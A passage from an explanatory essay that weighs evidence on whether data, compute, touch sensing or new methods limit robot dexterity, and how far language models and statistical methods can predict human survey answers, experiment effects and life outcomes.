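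Physical Intelligence has reported a different kind of transfer, from one robot to another. Its π0.7 model, from April 2026, could fold laundry with a robot even though it had no recordings of that robot doing the job, because it had learned from other robots. If what a model learns on one robot carries over to others, a company doesn't have to fill the data gap separately for each new robot.

Combining familiar steps into new jobs is harder. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80% of single-step tasks it had practised, 57% of longer tasks it had practised, and 32% of longer tasks it had not. The best earlier result on unpractised tasks was about 15%. So the method is improving quickly at the skill its critics say it lacks, but it still fails at about two-thirds of the unpractised tasks.

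### More compute for the same data

GEN-0's engineers found that a model with one billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. For the larger models, they fitted a scaling law that forecasts the error in predicted movements from the amount of data. They concluded that robotics was "no longer limited by data", since they could now collect as much as they needed and forecast its effect. Xiaomi's engineers, however, called the amount of data the main bottleneck for their own models, after finding that adding data reduced the error more than making the models larger did.

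A model that predicts movements more accurately may not complete more tasks, so Generalist tested this on real robots, with judges who did not know which model was running. More training data did raise success. Zholus and colleagues also found a close link between prediction error and success, using a model that predicts summaries instead of pixels, as LeCun proposed. Models trained with less than about 10²² operations could not handle objects in a simulated kitchen, while those trained with more could. On a real robot, only models with at least two billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking something up. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

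Those results support the idea that compute matters, though 10²² operations is only about a two-thousandth of what GPT-4 took to train. Large companies could easily afford far more, so if compute were the main thing missing, somebody would probably have shown it by now with existing data.

### A car factory and a general-purpose language model

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, and 96% of its attempts succeeded. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. At 96%, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day would make 40 mistakes, and somebody would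 still need to catch them.

The model's results on other jobs were more uneven. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, up from zero for the earlier model. It took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. Such fast improvement suggests that many remaining failures are ordinary engineering problems, though DeepMind's account doesn't separate the effects of data, compute and method.

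General-purpose language models can also control robots, with help from other software. Nie and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a set of robot tools. The model chose each step, while separate programs found a grip, planned a path and controlled the contact. It completed some jobs without any demonstrations, but not reliably enough to keep using the method.

With a few demonstrations and no further training, the system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on one set of simulated tasks and 92.4% on a version with altered conditions. This suggests that knowledge from text and pictures can replace some robot experience. However, sensors don't wear out in a simulation, and contact between objects follows simplified rules. The language model supplied common sense while other software handled movement, so Goldberg's advice to rely on conventional engineering looks sensible here.

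### What a fingertip can feel

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. When he wrote in September 2025, the American companies Tesla and Figure planned to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks argued that a video shows where the fingers go, but not what they feel or how hard they press, and that people depend on both.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and help people recognise shapes and textures. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Pacinian corpuscles pick up vibrations from further away, and Ruffini endings respond to stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched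 and how hard it is pulling.

Brooks's best evidence comes from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. She tried again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She kept failing to pick up a match, couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled when turning the match round. She lit a match in the end but took four times as long, although she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand.

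One reader of the post objected that this test is unfair to robots, because a person who loses touch after relying on it all their life will struggle, but a machine that never had it might learn to do the same job with other sensors. Brooks replied that he had nothing against other sensors and was criticising only the plan to use ordinary cameras. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from most people's, and that a person without touch can't reach into a bag, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one.

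The reader's objection to the match experiment is strong. Brooks's reply about the bag is also convincing, because a camera doesn't help where it can't see. So whether a robot needs touch may depend on the job.

Brooks adds that companies may be teaching robots the wrong thing as well as using the wrong data. Most current systems learn a rule that maps the latest sensor readings directly to the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and says researchers still have to work out how a machine could learn both the plan and the adjustments. If he is right, touch would remain a research problem even with a perfect artificial fingertip.

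### What robots can do without it

Dexterity doesn't always depend on human-like fingers and touch. Most working robots still have hands with two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Physical Intelligence's robots have used such hands, guided only by cameras, to spread peanut butter and turn a key in a lock. Generalist's robots fold boxes and pack phones, but its models also use unspecified "other sensor" readings, so their results can't show that cameras alone are enough.

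These successes are awkward for Brooks, but they don't refute his main claim. He was writing about robots that learn from videos of bare hands and are supposed to do every manual job a person can. The successful systems mostly learned from people who steered robots or held grippers. When a box flap resists, a person holding a gripper can feel it and push harder. Even if nobody records that feeling, the recorded movement includes its effect. A robot can copy the movement when everything goes as it did in the recording, but it may not notice when something starts to slip.

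Better fingers haven't yet helped robots as much as one might hope. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a DeepMind model from July that could control a five-fingered hand with 22 separate movements, tie knots and seal a plastic bag. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the hand sealed a bag in 40% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%, while the same model succeeded 74% of the time on general jobs of picking things up and putting them down with two-fingered grippers. Those jobs are easier, so the figures don't show that grippers are better, only that a more human hand is not enough without a good way to control it.

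The same hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36% of attempts to screw one in. To unscrew a bulb, a robot just has to keep turning it, but to screw one in, it has to line up the thread, which people do largely by feeling it catch. Brooks would expect roughly this pattern, although the gap could also arise because the hand and the bulb hide the thread from the camera.

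### Is the machinery or the learning at fault?

Newman's 2026 list of obstacles includes both hardware faults and things that robots have yet to learn. Some robot hands can make as many as 27 separate movements, slightly more than a human hand, but none matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, strength, sensitivity and reliability. Companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single robot fingertip, but the sensors wear out under heavy use, and training can't make them last longer.

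Walking adds further problems. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so it can badly injure someone if it falls. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. Newman notes that wheeled robots avoid much of this difficulty and can carry heavier batteries, but they can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

The other obstacles Newman describes are mainly problems of learning. A robot has to find a grip on an oddly shaped object, react when a floppy one shifts, and pick the right thing out of a crowded cupboard. It also has to clear a path to the spice jar at the back, change its plan when a child runs into the kitchen, and know where the family keeps its towels. Language models already help with planning and common sense, and some of the rest seems learnable from larger datasets.

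Letting a person control a robot remotely can show whether it needs more training or better hardware. If the person can do the job through the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the robot needs to learn more. Around 2008, researchers at Stanford filmed a robot called PR1 tidying a living room while somebody steered it. The hardware for slow tidying has therefore existed for many years, and since remote operators usually feel little or nothing through the robot, tidying can't depend on a fine sense of touch. The robot's hands and sensors would probably be a serious handicap for an operator trying to light a match or sew on a button.

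Better machinery would also produce better data. Brooks describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the force at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record touch. Recordings like these could show whether adding touch improves learning, but companies would have to make them from scratch, because the hundreds of thousands of hours they have already recorded mostly lack touch data.

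### The price of a few millimetres

Missing sensors may limit a robot even if it has plenty of recordings. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance, the gap between the two. The arm learned by copying N successful demonstrations. For each clearance, its failure rate followed a scaling law:

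failure rate = k × N^(−b)

With 10 millimetres of clearance, b was 0.72, so ten times as many demonstrations cut failures to 10^(−0.72), or 19%, of their former level. With 4 millimetres, b was only 0.19, so the same increase cut failures to 65%. An arm that had failed 40 times in 100 would then fail about 8 times with the wider clearance and 26 times with the narrower one.

| Clearance | b | Failures left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve failures |
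|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 19% | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 26% | 3.3 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 45% | 7 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 65% | 38 times |

So extra data helps much less when a job needs more precision. Xu and colleagues fitted a second formula, in which the data needed for a given success rate grows without limit as the clearance shrinks towards a certain value. That value was 2.35 millimetres with one camera watching the scene and another on the arm's wrist, and 3.85 millimetres without the wrist camera. According to the formula, an arm with both cameras could learn to work with a clearance of 3 millimetres, but no number of demonstrations would be enough without the wrist camera.

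This supports Brooks's general argument that a learner needs the right sensors before more data can help. But the useful sensor was a better-placed camera, and the comparison did not include touch.

Cleaner demonstrations also moved the limit, to 1.27 millimetres. The original demonstrator was a program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. Another program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only half the time, but the arm learned more from its successes. The corrections had probably made the original demonstrations harder to learn from, because nearly identical views could come before a nudge sideways or a push forwards. Engineers can therefore get past an apparent limit with better examples as well as better sensors.

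The experiments took place only in simulation, with one training run for each combination of clearance and amount of data. The arm learned only by copying, whereas GEN-1's robots also improved through their own attempts. Physical Intelligence's robot put a real key into a lock, which usually leaves much less than a millimetre to spare, although the keyhole's shape helps guide the key. The limits were therefore found in one simulated system, but there is no obvious reason why real robots wouldn't also need increasingly more data as clearances shrink.

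Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows how the company's customers deal with such problems in practice. They met different difficulties, such as a garment that was inside out or an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop, but they all improved their robots in much the same way, by collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it, and using the failures to decide what to record next. One team had a robot smoothing metal parts after four days of this. This fits the description of an engineering problem, as long as the whole process doesn't have to be repeated for each new workplace.

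### Testing robots in other people's homes

Nearly all these results come from the companies that built the models and chose the jobs, objects and places. Xiaomi tested its robots in rooms that were new to them, but the company already knew the rooms. A fairer test would use the homes of volunteers with no connection to any robot company. Outside testers would choose the jobs on the day, give each robot one attempt at each job, allow no remote help and publish every result. The jobs should include emptying a washing machine, where a camera can see most of the contact, and finding a key at the bottom of a full bag, where the bag hides the contact from the camera.

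If more data is enough, success in these homes should keep rising as companies collect more. If Generalist or a rival had ten times as many hours of recordings and its robots did hardly any better in unfamiliar homes, that would count heavily against this view, even if the robots could fold many boxes in their own workplace. A company could test the case for compute by training much larger models on the same recordings. If those models did little better, compute would not be the main obstacle.

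Brooks's view would be weaker if robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers could find the key, button a shirt and light a match about as fast as a person. The testers could also take robots with touch sensors, train one model with the sensors on and another with them off, and test each on the same jobs. If touch made no difference even to the hidden jobs, it would be hard to argue that touch was what robots lacked. If it made a large difference after only a few hundred hours of touch recordings, companies that had relied on video would have to collect new data that included touch.

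A skilled person should also steer each robot through the same jobs. If the person succeeded where the robot's own model failed, the hands would be good enough for those jobs, and the failures could come from too little data or from a poor way of learning. To separate these, the testers could show the robot a job once in one home and have it repeat the job in the next, which people do easily. Success across dozens of homes would be strong evidence against the claim that robots need a new idea to generalise. If the robot still had to practise for an hour in every home after training on millions of hours of recordings, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

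## Human behaviour: how much of what people do can be predicted at all?

Somebody who invites the whole office to a party could ask a machine to write a believable reply from a typical colleague, estimate how many people will come, predict whether a particular colleague will accept, or forecast whether she will still work there in six years. People call all four tasks "modelling human behaviour", but a machine can be good at one and poor at the others.

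A reply is believable if some colleague might have written it. GPT-4.5 likewise produced replies a person might have written when interrogators took it for the human in 73% of their conversations. An estimate of the turnout can be accurate even if many guesses about individuals are wrong, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Predicting a particular colleague's answer requires knowing something about her, and her career also depends on events that haven't happened yet. An ordinary adult can write the reply and make a decent guess about the turnout or a friend's answer. Hardly anyone can forecast another person's life six years ahead, so a machine could reach human level without being able to do that.

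Machines are still far from perfect at the three kinds of prediction. The models may lack the right data or a good way to learn from it. Or people may be partly unpredictable, in which case no model could do much better. That would make the problem hard in the sense that matters most here. This obstacle is separate from the amount of computation a learner would need, which was the subject of van Rooij and colleagues' theorem.

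### When people disagree with themselves

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's error comes from people's own inconsistency by asking them the same questions twice. If people give the same answer 80% of the time, and a model matches their first answers 68% of the time, then the model is 85% as accurate (68/80) as people are at repeating themselves. This is a fairer score than 68%, since people don't match their own answers perfectly either.

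Self-agreement is a practical estimate of the noise ceiling, but a model's accuracy can exceed a person's self-agreement. If a woman says yes to a certain question nine times out of ten, the chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. It does better because its prediction is compared with one noisy answer, while self-agreement compares two noisy answers with each other.

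For yes-or-no questions with 80% self-agreement, the best possible score is between 80% and 89%. It would be 80% if people were certain about some questions and tossed a coin for the rest, and about 89% if they were equally unsure about all of them. Both figures assume that a person's two answers to the same question are independent. But people may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are, or change their minds for a good reason.

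Dividing by self-agreement also makes weak models look good. If 60% of people choose the most common answer, and people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, a program that always predicts the most common answer scores 75% (60/80) without using any information about individuals.

### Predicting averages

Groups are much more predictable than their members. Suppose each of 1,000 people independently has a 60% chance of accepting an invitation. Nobody could expect to predict individual answers with more than 60% accuracy, but there is a 95% chance that between about 570 and 630 people will accept.

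Social scientists often want to know an average of this kind, such as how much a message changes people's opinions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the material, and used the differences between versions to predict the effects. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. In the final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, the correlation stayed high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling results.

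A model's predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be far off in size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though each prediction is double the real effect. In a commentary on the *Nature* version, the researcher Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 estimated the effects at about twice their real size. Combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. GPT-4 and experts both did less well on a second set of 15 very large studies, where they were about equally good.

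*The AI interviewer* describes two other tests of this kind. In one, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as a reminder might bring more young people to a party but put older ones off. In the other, language models' predictions were correct about 78% of the time across 276 field experiments in economics. Language models therefore already predict simple average effects about as well as specialists, and engineers can correct a consistent exaggeration. The models have more difficulty predicting which people will respond differently.

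### Centaur and the next choice

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict individual choices across much of psychology with one model. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on data from 90% of the participants and kept the rest for testing. This took five days on a single chip, because they left the original 70 billion parameters unchanged and trained only a small number of new ones. The resulting model, also called Centaur, takes an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

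The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice people actually made. (The percentages are geometric means, calculated from the paper's error scores.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
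| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

The specialised models are formulas for behaviour in particular tasks, such as weighing possible gains against possible losses. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment, and the extra training also helped with tasks that were not in Psych-101. But some of those tasks were similar to tasks in Psych-101. One kept the kind of task but changed the spaceships in its story to magic carpets. Another was a gambling task with three options, and Psych-101 had none with exactly three but some with more.

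The logic problems were a bigger change, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all studies of logical reasoning from the training data. They came from an American law school entrance test that normally offers five answers to each question. If the experiment also offered five, giving each answer an equal chance would have scored 20%, slightly better than Centaur.

Some cognitive scientists object that Centaur fits people's answers without proposing a mechanism for how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) therefore calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. The same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar objection but considers Psych-101 a valuable resource.

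Other critics tested how human Centaur's behaviour is. Science (2025) reported that Centaur could recall far more digits and react faster than a person could. Researchers at Zhejiang University in China changed the instructions, for example telling Centaur always to give one particular answer. It often still predicted what participants had chosen under the original instructions. One of the critics warned, in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, that without such tests people might "prematurely conclude that a unified model can already capture human cognition".

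Binz's team had not answered Live Science's questions before publication, but their paper partly addresses the complaint about theory. It presents prediction as a first step and shows how Centaur can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of varying reliability. The researchers used a separate language model to generate a possible rule, which was that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, so the researchers looked at the cases the rule had missed. They found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighed both considerations predicted the choices as well as Centaur did and was simple enough for a person to understand.

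This is a good answer to the claim that such a model can't contribute to psychology, but it doesn't address the tests that used digits and altered instructions. Those tests matter for prediction as well as theory, because a model whose predictions don't account for a new instruction will be wrong about everyone who follows it.

### Simulating particular people

Centaur is given a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, but someone predicting a colleague's answer usually has to rely on what they know about her from elsewhere. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much such knowledge helps. Their software interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, asking about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running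 survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, survey answers or both, but left out the answers the model had to predict. They first used OpenAI's GPT-4o, then switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for a revision in November 2026. The table gives the revised results for 150 survey questions.

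| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Share of self-agreement | Progress from the most common answer to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
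| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the most informative because it excludes any accuracy gained by guessing what most people think. By this measure, a language model given only a person's demographic details did little better than guessing the majority view. With the interviews and surveys, it got two-thirds of the way to self-agreement, which strongly suggests that much of the original gap came from missing information rather than from people being unpredictable.

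Decision trees, an older method that sorts people with a series of simple questions, did about as well, matching 72.6% of answers using demographic details and other survey answers. Unlike the language model, they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question being predicted.

More of the same information may not help much. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A better language model may not help much either. The first version of the study became known for finding that interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. With a much newer model, the equivalent figure is 87%, though the comparison is only rough because the researchers also revised their analysis.

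The simulations failed at the money games. In one of them, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave a typical error of 0.28. The simulations with interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. People were therefore consistent enough for a model to have predicted their choices better, but either the interviews lacked the necessary information or the language model didn't use it. The simulations also chose the most profitable option more often than people do. An interview records how people describe themselves, and Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use.

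The simulations were fairly accurate about individuals but unrealistic as a group. In five experiments run on both the participants and their simulations, simulations based on demographic details exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. The simulated people's answers also varied less than real people's. Three members of the team later founded a company that simulates human behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in such methods, but they had already designed the study and collected the data.

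*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker results for individuals. It tested simulations, or "digital twins", of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, using new studies on subjects as varied as hiring algorithms and misinformation. Accuracy depended on how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chooses 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 4, the twin is off by two of a possible six steps, so its accuracy is 67%. By this measure, random answers scored 62.9%, twins based only on demographic details 74.6%, and twins based on all the answers 74.8%.

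The full twins were slightly better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the average correlation was still only 0.197, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

The two studies differ mainly in how closely the known answers resembled the unknown ones. Park and colleagues often predicted one political or social attitude from others in the same survey, whereas the twins were used to predict answers on new subjects from old answers. Knowing that someone votes for the Greens helps to predict her opinion of a new motorway, but probably doesn't help to predict whether she will come to a party. Park and colleagues say that interviews about fashion would do little to help predict exercise habits.

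Reactions to social media posts are closer to everyday behaviour. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, 27 language models took on the roles of 1,511 Serbian participants. They scored 0.29 at predicting whether a person would like or dislike a post, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A conventional program that learned from the words in the posts scored 0.36. Most of the language models' success therefore seems to have come from identifying popular posts, and little from information about the person.

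### Predicting how a life will turn out

The best-known test of long-range prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had visited or questioned the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of them, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The researchers had to predict the same outcomes for others in the group.

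The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, such as trouble paying bills, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

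Many teams used machine learning, but their best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a closely related one, at age 9. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the teams had found most of the patterns their methods could find in the data, and that the remaining error had other causes.

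For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues visited 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They divide the average squared error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error arises because a model has not found the best prediction for people with a given set of answers. Irreducible error arises because people with identical answers still turn out differently, and no new learning method can reduce it while the variables stay the same.

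The case of a boy referred to as Charles shows how irreducible error arises. The best model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. He attended an online school and usually did his lessons in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term the study measured, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. Nobody could have recorded these events when he was 9, because they hadn't happened yet.

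Other errors came from facts that researchers could have recorded but didn't. A girl called Lola got 3.75 when the model had predicted 3.04. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. A survey could have asked about such helpers. "Irreducible" error therefore depends partly on what researchers chose to ask, as well as on people themselves.

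The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually difficult to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a formula that used a single variable was 0.01.

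Some outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.53 for family income and 0.62 for the child's height. But a formula using only the child's sex and relative height at age 9 predicted height as well as the model did. Outcomes about parents were also easier to predict than outcomes about the children, perhaps because adults' lives change less.

### Would more compute or more data have helped?

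Running these teams' methods with more compute would have made little difference, since thousands of models for each outcome predicted it barely better than a single variable did. Newer methods might do better. Some developers now train foundation models on many different tables of data, so that the models can apply patterns from those tables to a new one. Cantrell and colleagues say nobody knows how well these would work on their data. Such a model could reduce learning error, but it would still have had no information about Charles's basement.

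More families would also reduce learning error. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate and pairwise effects, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. The Challenge provided outcomes for about 2,000 families. Government records can cover millions of people, which should help, though each further increase tends to help less.

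Adding variables can make predictions better or worse. A question about neighbours might have improved the prediction for Lola, but with each added question the model has more to learn from the same number of families. The interviews also revealed no short list of missing questions that would have improved the predictions for most of the children. One boy had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement, and another child had a wealthy family from another state as mentors.

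Asking people the right question can improve predictions more than collecting a huge number of records. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of births and adoptions in which a small survey produced better predictions than much larger government registers, mainly because it recorded whether people intended to have children. This fits the results for simulated people, where the interviews and surveys helped far more than a newer language model seems to have.

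The ceiling on prediction is harder to measure for lives than for survey answers, because nobody can live the same six years twice. The low scores therefore can't prove that lives are unpredictable, and a model trained on far more people and better questions might score higher. But it would have to make its forecast before anything in the intervening years had happened. A model given weekly updates could have lowered its forecast after Charles moved to the basement, but by then it would have been predicting only a few weeks ahead, which is much easier.
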